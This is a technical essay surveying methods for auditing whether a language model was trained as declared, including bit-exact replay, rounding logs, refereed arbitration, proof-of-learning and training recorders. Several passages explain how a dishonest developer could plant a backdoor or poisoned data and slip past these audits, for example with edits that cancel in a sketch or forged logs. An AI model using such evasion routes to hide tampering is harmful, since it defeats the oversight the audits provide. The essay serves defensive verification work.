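Donaghy and colleagues write that the whole run results in a single hash, which "definitively proves" that the developers trained the model exactly as declared. No hash can do that alone, because the developer computes it. A dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in the weights after step 50,000 and then carry on with the published recipe. The log would contain correct hashes of the state before the edit and the state one step later, and the final hash would match the released model. The only false claim would be that the published computation leads from step 50,000 to step 50,001. An auditor who replayed that step would find the mismatch, but every other step would pass.

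The claim therefore holds only once auditors have replayed every step. The developers accept that no single person with ordinary hardware could do this, and they propose dividing the work among many volunteers, much as different people review different parts of an open-source program. Until the volunteers have covered the whole run, the strength of the evidence depends on how many steps they have replayed. Replaying 1,000 steps chosen at random would give them about a one in eighty chance of catching an edit that affected a single step.

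Anyone who relies on the volunteers' results also has to trust the volunteers. A false report that a step passed is more dangerous than a false report of a mismatch, which does little harm because others can rerun the step. A dishonest developer could submit thousands of false passes under invented names, and nobody would know until an honest auditor happened to replay the altered step. Donaghy and colleagues do not explain how their scheme would prevent this.

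The hashes also stop at the end of pretraining. Open-1B predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Most widely used models go through several further stages, often including reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat exactly because two different programs run the same model. One generates the answers, and the other recomputes each token's probability to work out how to change the weights. *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, explains that the two programs split up the work differently and can therefore add the same numbers in different orders.

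A rounding difference during generation can change which word the model picks, and the model then trains on different text. The developer could avoid this by recording the answers and publishing them as data. An auditor could then replay the updates, but would still have to rerun the generating program to confirm that the model had written those answers. This may be solvable, since Hatta reports that the team behind SGLang, another program for running models, has helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. If the model uses outside tools during training, the developer would also have to record everything the tools returned, as Gensyn already advises users of its own software for running models.

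Another gap is RepOps, the library that does the arithmetic, which the developers describe as proprietary even though they released their training code. If the library contained a bug, or a deliberate addition, that altered the gradient whenever a certain phrase appeared in the training text, the cluster and the auditor's computer would both make the same alteration, and the hashes would match. A complete audit would still rule out private training text, extra steps and direct edits to the weights, as long as the library did only the arithmetic it was supposed to do.

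Outsiders could close this gap by writing their own version of the library and checking that it gives the same bits. They would need an exact description of every rounding decision, and Gensyn's published descriptions conflict on one of them. Donaghy and colleagues say that RepOps avoids fused multiply-add instructions, while Gensyn says in its documentation that RepOps uses them for all its sums. The documentation accompanies a tool for running finished models, so the two accounts may describe different versions of RepOps. Either convention would work if every machine followed it, but someone rebuilding the library has to know which one Open-1B used.

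Checking an old run can also require old software. In its documentation for the same tool, Gensyn warns that some receipts, the records that let others repeat a run, no longer pass on the current release because an update changed the last bits of one operation. It tells users to check old receipts with the old software. Auditors of Open-1B will likewise need the version of RepOps used to train it, or a later one that gives the same bits, for as long as anyone wants to check the model. Under Hatta's requirements, developers would distribute such libraries as part of the release.

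### Gensyn's interest in the result

Gensyn has a commercial stake in exact replay. It developed RepOps for a planned market in computing power, which Gensyn's *Verde* describes as open to anyone from data centres to people with MacBooks. Customers in that market would need a way to check work done by strangers. The company has since applied the technology to Delphi, a platform for betting on future events where AI models decide the outcome of each market. Gensyn (2026), which announced Delphi, lists the investment firms a16z crypto, CoinFund and Galaxy Digital among the network's backers. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Delphi's trading fees go towards buying back the network's token, $AI, and the development company builds auditable AI models. If customers and regulators came to expect exact replay, Gensyn would be well placed to sell it.

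This is a reason to want outside confirmation, which the release makes possible in principle. So far, most of the evidence comes from the developers. Engineering problems interrupted the run, and they completed it in seven segments, each restarting from a saved checkpoint and repeating some earlier steps. They used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that each restart had followed the same path. That is good evidence that the cluster could repeat its own work. But Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps anyone has replayed on a different kind of chip, and the ability to do this is what distinguishes Open-1B from a run in PyTorch's deterministic mode.

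*Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Gensyn and New York University, won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference, in May 2026. The award was for the technique and came months before Open-1B was released. As of early October 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published an audit of the model itself.

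## Exact checks through recorded rounding and arbitration

Open-1B's auditors can match the developer's results bit for bit only because everyone uses the same slow library. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a method that lets the developer and the auditor use different chips and ordinary software. The developer records how it rounded certain results, and the auditor copies those choices.

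An auditor who finds a mismatch has to convince other people, most of whom cannot afford to rerun the training. Srivastava and colleagues narrow the dispute until a third party can settle it by redoing a small part of the run. Gensyn uses a similar procedure in a system called Verde, published in February 2025. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such procedures assume two honest runs always give identical results, so both groups had to deal with rounding first.

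Both groups write about companies that train models for paying clients, and they call the company the trainer. The client's instructions specify what the trainer should run. For a fully open release, the developer is the trainer, and the published data and code replace the client's instructions.

### Why extra digits are not enough

Different chips usually disagree only in the last digits of a result, so one remedy is to calculate with extra digits and then round them off. Srivastava and colleagues do the arithmetic in 64 bits and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, both when the model makes its predictions and when the code computes the gradient. Slightly different 64-bit results from two chips then nearly always round to the same 32-bit number.

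Rounding sometimes fails to make two slightly different results match, as the sum of 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2 shows. The calculation uses 32 bits, with a final rounding to 16. The two 16-bit numbers closest to the sum are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. Adding the numbers in the order given produces about 23.3828144, which is just above the midpoint and rounds up to 23.390625. Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first produces exactly 23.3828125, a tie that the standard rule rounds down to 23.375. Rounding increases the difference between the two answers from about 0.000002 to about 0.016, a factor of roughly 8,000.

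Two results round to different values only when they fall on opposite sides of a midpoint or when one lands exactly on it. But a training step produces millions of results, and after a single mismatch the two runs diverge.

### Recording the direction of rounding

The trainer therefore records which way it rounded. Suppose both the trainer and the auditor round to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. The trainer rounds down to 2 and logs "down". The auditor would have rounded up to 3, but reads the log and rounds down to 2.

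Copying every rounding direction would introduce new errors. If the trainer's chip computes 2.9999 and the auditor's computes 3.0001, the trainer rounds up to 3 and the auditor rounds down to 3. An auditor who copied the trainer's direction would round 3.0001 up to 4. So the trainer logs a direction only when its result is close to a midpoint. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally.

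In symbols, if r(x) is the rounded value of x, the trainer logs a direction when

|x − r(x)| > τ

where τ is a threshold. If the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers counts as 1, the left-hand side can never exceed 0.5, and a threshold near 0.5 means that the trainer logs almost no directions. Srivastava and colleagues set τ separately for each kind of layer by measuring how far the results of different chips diverged. They arrived at 0.499 for normalisation layers, which rescale values, 0.465 for an ordinary matrix multiplication and 0.305 for a convolution, an operation common in image models that adds up many products.

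Gensyn objects that nothing guarantees that differences between the chips' results will stay within the extra digits. If they didn't, the auditor would sometimes round differently from the trainer despite the log, and an honest trainer would fail the audit. Srivastava and colleagues rely on measurement, reporting that a threshold above 0.25 was sufficient for the standard operations they tried.

The log also lets a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's chip choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's result will fall near a midpoint, and so pick whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all these models still come from the agreed data and settings, and that auditors need so few corrections that the choice is limited.

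### Tests on two small models

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA chips: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from random starting weights for 100 passes through 50,000 small images. They also continued training GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. For every pairing of chips, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. Without the log, the runs diverged, even when both sides calculated in 64 bits and rounded to 32.

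| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Entries in the log | About 456 million | About 92 million |
| Size of the log | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | About 25 | About 21 |

With unoptimised prototype code, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log is compact because each entry has only three possible values, so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and fit into one byte. Ordinary file compression and coarser rounding reduced the logs further, to 91 MB and 18 MB.

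The auditor used only about 20 of the tens or hundreds of millions of entries logged in each step. But the trainer has to log every entry, because it can't tell in advance which results will fall on the other side of a midpoint on a different chip. With much coarser rounding, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests, but the trainer's steps took longer.

The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so at 91 MB each its logs would take up around 7 terabytes, for a model whose weights fit into less than 100 MB. GPT-2's 18 MB covered a batch of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take up about 14 petabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as all of that run's checkpoints. This is a rough estimate and probably too low, because Open-1B is a larger model with more results to round per token. Gensyn raises the same objection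 about storage but understates the problem, because it attributes the 18 MB to the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights.

Srivastava and Boneh later worked with two researchers from Pearl Research Labs on a method that needs no log. For *Hawkeye*, they worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores add and round, and wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. On the older Ampere chips, for example, a tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total and then the other eight, while on the newer Hopper chips it adds all sixteen at once. The auditor needs to know only which chip the trainer used, and the trainer does no extra work. The program matched the real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

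It is slow, though, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. The researchers have not yet built it into a complete model. Attention, other operations and chips from other makers would need similar investigation.

### How an auditor proves a mismatch

Once both sides can produce the same bits, a mismatch is evidence of wrongdoing. But the auditor could be lying about it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore adapt the "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose computers can check only very small calculations. Those computers act as the judges in the original game. In the version for training, the judge is a third party who can redo a small part of the run but not all of it. The audit works as follows:

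1. The trainer gives the auditor the training settings, the random numbers, the rounding log and the root of a Merkle tree built from its checkpoints.
2. The auditor trains the model again, corrects its rounding from the log, and builds its own tree.
3. If the two roots match, the audit ends. If they don't, the two sides search their trees by repeated halving for the first checkpoint that differs.
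4. The judge needs to look only at the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

In their timing tests, Srivastava and colleagues added a hash to the tree every five steps. At that interval, the ResNet-50 run would have about 15,600 hashes, and the search would take fourteen rounds. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed fails the audit.

### How Verde narrows a dispute to one operation

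If the model is large, checking even a single step can be too much for a judge, who has to download a checkpoint of many gigabytes and hold it in memory. Verde narrows the dispute further. It follows refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013 for ordinary computer programs. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and if their answers differ, a referee with very little computing power decides between them. The client can be the referee. All the trainers use RepOps, Gensyn's library for fixing the order of the arithmetic, so honest trainers get bit-for-bit identical results and nobody needs a rounding log.

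Each trainer keeps a few checkpoints and repeats part of the run to find the disputed step only if there is a dispute. This avoids hashing the weights and optimizer state at every step, which would take about 2.5 seconds each time for a model with one billion weights and 15 seconds for one with eight billion.

Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Both send their 20 hashes to the referee, who finds the first pair that differs. The trainers go back to the last checkpoint they agree on, repeat the next 400 steps, and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the trainers repeat those 20 steps, this time hashing each one. They have then repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run. In general, with N checkpoints in each round, they repeat a fraction of

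1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

which is slightly more than 1/N. Keeping more checkpoints therefore saves work but takes more storage. For a model with eight billion weights in 32-bit numbers, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes and limit the repeated work to under 6%. With 100 checkpoints, the repeated work falls below 1.1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. These storage figures cover only the weights, and including the optimizer state would roughly triple them.

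The referee now knows the disputed step and has to find the first operation in it on which the trainers disagree. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, their counterparts in the gradient calculation, and the optimizer's updates. For each operation, both trainers write a short record containing its type, where its inputs come from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the referee a hash of each record. The checkpoint hashes from the earlier search are Merkle roots built from these records, so the referee can check that neither trainer has changed its records since then.

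The referee asks for the first record on which the trainers differ, and what happens next depends on the difference:

- If the records name different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the client's description of the model.
- If the records have different input hashes, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation. Both trainers have already agreed on that source, so only the correct hash will match it.
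- If the records differ only in their output hashes, the referee obtains the inputs and redoes that one operation.

Only the last case requires much calculation. Gensyn estimates that rerunning one operation instead of the whole step cuts the referee's computing and communication by a factor of about 100. The largest operation in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, and the referee can split it into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

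### Why one honest trainer is enough

If three trainers do the same job in Verde, one honest trainer will win against two dishonest ones who agree on a false answer, whereas the two would win a majority vote. All three start from the same weights, so if their final answers differ, there must be a first operation where the trainers in a dispute agree on the inputs but not on the output. The search finds this operation wherever the dishonest trainers choose to deviate. The referee then redoes it and rejects the false answer, because the result matches the output of the honest trainer, who did everything as the client specified.

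The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers give different false answers, the referee will reject all but one and accept the last. If they all give the same false answer, the referee will have no dispute to settle. Srivastava and colleagues similarly assume that at least one auditor is honest.

In *Refereed Learning* (2026), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman study a referee who uses help from two competing parties to decide which of two models is more accurate. Their proofs assume that one party is honest, but they argue that such protocols often seem to work when both parties are self-interested and want opposite outcomes. A rival laboratory that wants to catch a developer cheating might therefore be as useful as an honest auditor, unless it would rather make a deal with the developer.

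### What Verde costs

The referee does little work, but every trainer has to use RepOps, which is slower than standard software. Gensyn compared it with PyTorch and NVIDIA's own library, and measured how much longer each task took:

| Model | Chip | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
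| Llama-3.1-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

Gensyn's headline figures are an overhead of less than 30% for multiplying large matrices and around 60% for Llama-3.1-1B. The Llama figure is fair for the A100, but the same model took almost five times as long to train on the T4, an older chip with less memory. The matrix figure is harder to reconcile with Gensyn's detailed results, which show overheads for large matrices of about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on the RTX 3090. Overheads are higher for small matrices because a fixed order of addition leaves more of the chip idle.

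These comparisons also use 32-bit numbers on both sides, but developers usually train language models in shorter formats that run faster on standard software. Donaghy and colleagues later measured far larger overheads for Open-1B's architecture, which ran 5.2 to 12.2 times slower than with standard 16-bit software.

A client also pays for the job at least twice, since two trainers have to run it. Each run costs 67% more than an ordinary one, so the total is about 3.3 times the cost of a single ordinary run, even if no dispute arises.

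### Applying the methods to a published model

Arbitration solves one of the problems with Open-1B's volunteer audits. If a volunteer falsely claims that a step doesn't match, the developer can ask a referee to settle it, and the public would not have to trust either side. But if a volunteer falsely reports that a step passed, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

Both methods also need the trainer to take part. A company that trains for a client has a reason to answer an auditor because it wants to be paid. A developer who released a model for free two years ago may have closed down or deleted its records, and its failure to respond would prove very little. Publishing everything in advance removes much of this problem. Open-1B comes with a hash for every step, so an auditor can locate a mismatch without the developer's help. For Srivastava and colleagues' method to allow this,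 the developer would also have to publish the full rounding log.

Teutsch and Reitwießner reject the assumption that an honest volunteer will keep checking for nothing in a large public system. Paying people to check fails because they can collect the money without checking anything, and paying only for errors fails because people stop looking if they never expect to find any. Their solution makes some workers deliberately submit wrong answers at random and offers a large prize for finding them.

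A model's developer could borrow this idea by planting a few false hashes in the published log, which would expose lazy volunteers who reported that those steps had passed. But a dishonest developer who invents volunteers would already know which hashes were false, so an independent body would have to plant them.

Scale is the other obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues left testing their method on training across several GPUs for future work. Verde's experiments also used one GPU at a time, and only Open-1B has since extended RepOps to a cluster. Neither paper tested full training of a model with more than about a billion weights.

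Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) object in *TAO* that exact replay means giving up chip makers' mature libraries and forces programmers to redesign parallel operations by hand. They keep the search that narrows a dispute to one operation, but accept any result within a tolerance.

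## The view that approximate checks are enough

Exact replay is slow and works only if the developer planned for it. Pythia, OLMo and Apertus were trained with ordinary software, so anyone checking them on different hardware needs a less strict test.

Yao and colleagues accept small differences in single operations. Other researchers extend the same tolerance to whole stretches of training. An auditor replays part of the run and accepts a result close to the published checkpoint. The auditor can use less compute by instead checking each checkpoint for statistical traces of the text that supposedly produced it, which requires no training.

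### Proof-of-learning

The best-known approximate check began as a way to settle ownership disputes. If a thief claims a stolen model, the real owner can produce a record of the training, which the thief doesn't have. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) ask the owner to log the weights at regular intervals, the data used in each step, hashes of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later loads one logged checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the logged ones.

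In the compact form given in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every pair of neighbouring checkpoints satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the i-th logged set of weights, xᵢ is the data logged for the next stretch of training, and g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the set of weights produced by replaying that stretch. The function d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. The distance is often calculated by squaring the difference in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If only two weights differ, by 0.003 and 0.004, this distance is 0.005.

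To limit computation, Jia and colleagues replay only the few stretches in each pass through the data where the weights changed most, because they expect a forger's shortcuts to show up as large jumps. This rule makes sense against a thief who wants to avoid the computation of training, but it is poor at catching a developer who makes one small edit, because that edit need not produce a large jump.

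The verifier also checks the initial weights. These must either have a valid log of their own or pass a statistical test of whether they were drawn from the random distribution the owner names. Otherwise, a thief could claim that stolen weights were randomly initialized, train them for a few more steps and present a valid log.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. Later researchers built forged logs that passed the check with less computing, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck*. Even if the assumption had held, it would have been too weak for a fully open release, because a developer who plants a backdoor has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to hide the backdoor.

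The tolerance is another weakness. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few gradient updates, but one unreported training step moves the weights by about that much, so the check could miss it. A distance also reduces a billion differences to one number, so several different checkpoints can pass the same check, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

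### Data forging and the size of the tolerance

A tolerance is useful only if it separates honest reruns from false accounts of training. Whether such a tolerance exists depends partly on data forging, in which a developer keeps the genuine checkpoints but replaces a batch in the log with different data that would have produced nearly the same update. A developer could use this to deny having trained on a copyrighted book and blame the remaining discrepancy on hardware.

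Earlier work had presented the discrepancy as too small to tell apart from rounding, without measuring the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both. They trained four small networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, saved every checkpoint, and recomputed each step ten times from the checkpoint before it. The largest distances for LeNet, a network of 61,706 weights that reads handwritten digits, were roughly these:

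| How they recomputed a step | Largest distance |
|---|---|
| Same type of chip, 32-bit numbers | 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type of chip, 32-bit numbers | 10⁻⁷ |
| Same type of chip, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different type of chip, deterministic mode | 10⁻⁶ |
| Part of the arithmetic in BF16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Deterministic mode removed the differences on one type of chip but increased them between two types. The number format mattered more than model or batch size.

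The forgeries usually had much larger errors than honest training. When Suliman and colleagues replaced a whole batch, the forged update's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit training and about 100 times in BF16. They concluded that an auditor who has measured the honest error carefully can detect the existing attacks.

Replacing a single example is harder to detect. When one example in a batch of 100 was replaced and part of the arithmetic used BF16, the forging error was one to ten times the honest error. It was smallest for examples the model predicted well, because these barely affect the gradient. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them in BF16 with large batches. In a batch the size of Open-1B's, one sequence accounts for less than a thousandth of the update. Suliman and colleagues did not test models of that size, but they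 expect larger batches and shorter number formats to make forgery harder to detect.

To set the tolerance, an auditor has to measure how much honest runs differ for the particular model, number format and pair of chips, which is possible only if the developer says which chips it used. Suppose an auditor with an RTX 4090 finds that repeated runs of LeNet differ by 10⁻⁸ and sets the tolerance there. An honest developer who trained on a Tesla V100 would fail, because results from the two chips differ by ten to a hundred times as much. If the auditor raises the tolerance to avoid this, some forgeries may pass.

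Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues extend, would accept no error, because the same seed, software and hardware should give the same result. Suliman and colleagues call this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. But the stricter rule is clearly better if an auditor can rent the original type of chip and divide the work in the same way.

Even zero error might not prove which data was used, if two different batches could produce exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues proved that no two single examples can produce the same gradient in fully connected networks, a simple type in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Larger batches can, but the replacements the researchers constructed for images contained impossible pixel values. They conjecture that finding valid replacements is computationally infeasible. Their proofs do not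 cover transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

### What a checkpoint remembers

Replaying every stretch of training takes a lot of computing power, even with a perfect tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that needs little enough computation to run on every checkpoint. Their goal, which they call proof-of-training-data, is harder than that of Jia and colleagues. The check should catch a developer who lies about the data, even one willing to use more computing power than the original training took.

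Their test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just read. They call the data between two neighbouring checkpoints a segment. If the published account is true, the checkpoint at the end of a segment should predict that segment's text unusually well. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out text) − (loss of W on d)

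Held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. A positive value means that the model predicts the passage better than comparable text it has never seen. To see what one segment added, they subtract the value at the previous checkpoint:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.0 on held-out text and 2.9 on a passage from the segment just finished, so M is 0.1. If M was 0.02 one checkpoint earlier, then Δ is 0.08. An average over thousands of passages is informative, though a single passage is weak evidence.

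Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment of text was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. When they compared the checkpoints with the text in a different random order, the pattern disappeared.

They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. They needed no help from Pythia's developers, who had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. The effect was clearer in larger models. It faded late in training, when the learning rate is low, and was hard to see in the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest model. In the largest model, it remained clear to the end, even with a sample of 0.1% of the text.

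Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests take 1.3% as much computing as the original training if auditors calculate losses for 1% samples of the text. The tests need four such samples for each checkpoint, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as a training update.

The same measurements can reveal text that the developer claims to have used but skipped. Take the values of Δ for held-out passages and find the level below which the lowest 10% fall. If the model trained on a whole segment, very few of that segment's passages should fall below this level, say 1%. If the developer skipped half of them, the skipped half will look like held-out text, and about 10% of it will fall below. The overall share is then

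0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

Dividing by 10% gives 0.55. This ratio is an upper limit on the missing share, which in this example is really 0.5.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment missing. Even at 5%, the test consistently distinguished the altered segment from a complete one. The ratio was also a useful upper limit for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the one with 70 million weights. Because it is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to replay the segment, not proof that anything is missing.

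A developer might instead search for a second dataset that would also lead to the published weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues would calculate the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset and a number the developer chooses. Changing one letter in one document would then produce different starting weights and an unrelated order of the text. An auditor can test whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order. If the order is wrong, each passage from a segment is equally likely to have a Δ above or below the median for the training data. Chance alone would put 70 or more of 100 passages above the median only about once in 25,000 tries. Developers must adopt this rule before training, so it can't help with existing models.

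### Hidden text

The memory test can't find undisclosed text, because the auditor doesn't know which passages to try. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by enlarging one segment of the GPT-2 run, either by 50% with web text or by 5% with code from GitHub. The memory test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments, and replaying the segment exposed the addition. Replay also exposed the smallest addition they tried, one thirty-second (about 3%) of a segment in the smallest Pythia model.

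Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% of a segment is roughly 25 million tokens, the length of well over a hundred novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions, so it can't detect a single copyrighted work or the few documents that may be enough to plant a backdoor. It also misses small direct changes to the weights.

The method works better against a log that joins two separate runs, which a developer might use to hide what happened before the join. The weights change abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints show no memorization of the text supposedly used before it. If the developer invents intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the change, those checkpoints fail the memorization test.

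More elaborate statistics do not remove the need for replay. Nguyen and colleagues recorded figures such as the size and spread of the gradient at each step, and trained a model to recognise honest runs from them. They tested it on 2,700 runs of networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The statistics exposed runs in which a cheat had reversed the sign of many gradients, but no statistical detector they tried could identify fabricated runs that reused statistics from genuine training. Only replaying segments caught those. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor replays k at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

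1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Replaying 22 segments gives a 90% chance of catching at least one false segment if a tenth of them are false, but only about a 2% chance if one in a thousand is. Both figures assume that the developer committed to its checkpoints before learning which ones the auditor would replay. Publishing them all at once does this automatically.

The whole procedure took Nguyen and colleagues 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model first. Scientists who check many small runs can spread that work across the runs. An auditor with that much computing power who is checking one large language model could instead replay every segment of its training.

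### A record made during training

Replay is much easier while the original machines are still running. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a recording program that runs alongside the training code and occasionally repeats a step on the spot. The repeat uses the same compiled program on the same chips, so the recorder doesn't have to allow for differences between types of hardware. A verifier can later check the record without training anything.

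For each step, the recorder does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It calculates a random number from the record so far, which selects the step for replay with a probability of 1%. The trainer can't predict the result.
4. If it has selected the step, it repeats the declared computation on the declared batch. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

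Each entry must begin with the fingerprints that ended the previous one, and a digital signature protects the chain. This stops a developer from inserting unrecorded steps between two entries. When the developer releases a checkpoint, the recorder also stores a hash of the whole checkpoint, so editing the weights after training would produce a mismatch.

The fingerprint of the weights is a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them. The recorder multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. With a single random column (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a row of weights (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes

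0.5 − 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 3

Changing any one weight changes this number. To keep it at 3, someone has to change at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for instance by adding 1 to each of the first two. With 100 random columns, an edit would have to change at least 101 weights in the same row to leave the sketch unchanged. The check of one random weight is more likely to find an edit that changes so many weights.

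Data receive two hashes instead of a sketch. A secure hash covers the whole batch, and a rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is 32 in Liu and Sharma's example code. The rolling hash treats the tokens t₁ to t_L as digits of a large number in base a and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number p:

(t₁ · aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂ · aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod p

An auditor can hash a test question in the same way and search the record for it. A match is strong evidence that the passage was in a batch. If there is no match, no recorded batch contained those exact tokens, and the replayed steps are evidence that the developer did not train on anything outside the record. The memory test can't provide this kind of evidence that a text was not used. The search can work even when the developer keeps its data private, since the record contains only hashes. However, it would miss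 a paraphrase or translation of the question, which would have different hashes.

The strength of the assurance depends on the number of false steps. If each one has a 1% chance of being replayed, the recorder has about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps and about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of altered text that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model, but they spread the altered text evenly over the run. A developer who could fit all the poisoned documents into one batch would have a 99% chance of avoiding the check.

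The formal guarantee is also weak against a developer who designs an edit to cancel out in the sketch and leaves the optimizer state alone. Only the check of the randomly chosen weight could then expose the edit. If the edit changed 10,000 of two billion weights, a replayed step would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of catching it. Liu and Sharma tried to produce such edits on a model with 100 million weights, using full knowledge of the random matrix, and the sketch detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the sketch would detect other edits.

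Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2.02 billion weights, split across two H100 chips. Recording made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That is far less overhead than Open-1B's reproducible arithmetic adds, but outsiders still can't repeat the steps exactly on their own hardware, so the evidence is of a different kind. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead over 100 million tokens, while Open-1B's full run used 4,000 times as many.

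The record covers only what happens after recording starts. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the starting weights and would notice if they had already undergone undisclosed training. That is reasonable for a model that starts from random numbers, but much less so for one that continues from an earlier model. They also measure the size of the compiled training program, because a developer could otherwise hide training text inside it.

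Liu and Sharma's larger assumption is that nobody can copy or alter the recorder's obfuscated core. The recorder runs on the developer's own machines, in the same process as the developer's code, and a developer who extracted its signing keys could fabricate an entire record. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed, but they did not commission a professional security audit. The formal version of the design replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly, but they used the obfuscated program in practice because it is faster.

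## The view that proofs or protected hardware should replace reruns

Nearly every check described so far requires someone to repeat part of the training or record it while it runs. Most also need the training text, so outsiders can't use them on, say, a hospital's model trained on patient records. Some researchers would instead have the developer produce a certificate that others can check quickly without repeating any training. The certificate could be a cryptographic proof of the whole computation or a statement signed by the chip that did the training. The developer could also sign its own statement, which takes almost no effort but is much weaker evidence.

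### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, apply this to the claim that a developer trained a particular model correctly on a particular dataset. Their system, Kaizen, works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint, like a hash, but the developer can later prove facts about the data behind it without revealing them.
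2. The developer writes the calculations in a training step as equations between whole numbers. The equations cover the model's predictions, the gradient and the update.
3. After each step, the developer commits to the new weights and proves that they satisfy the equations.
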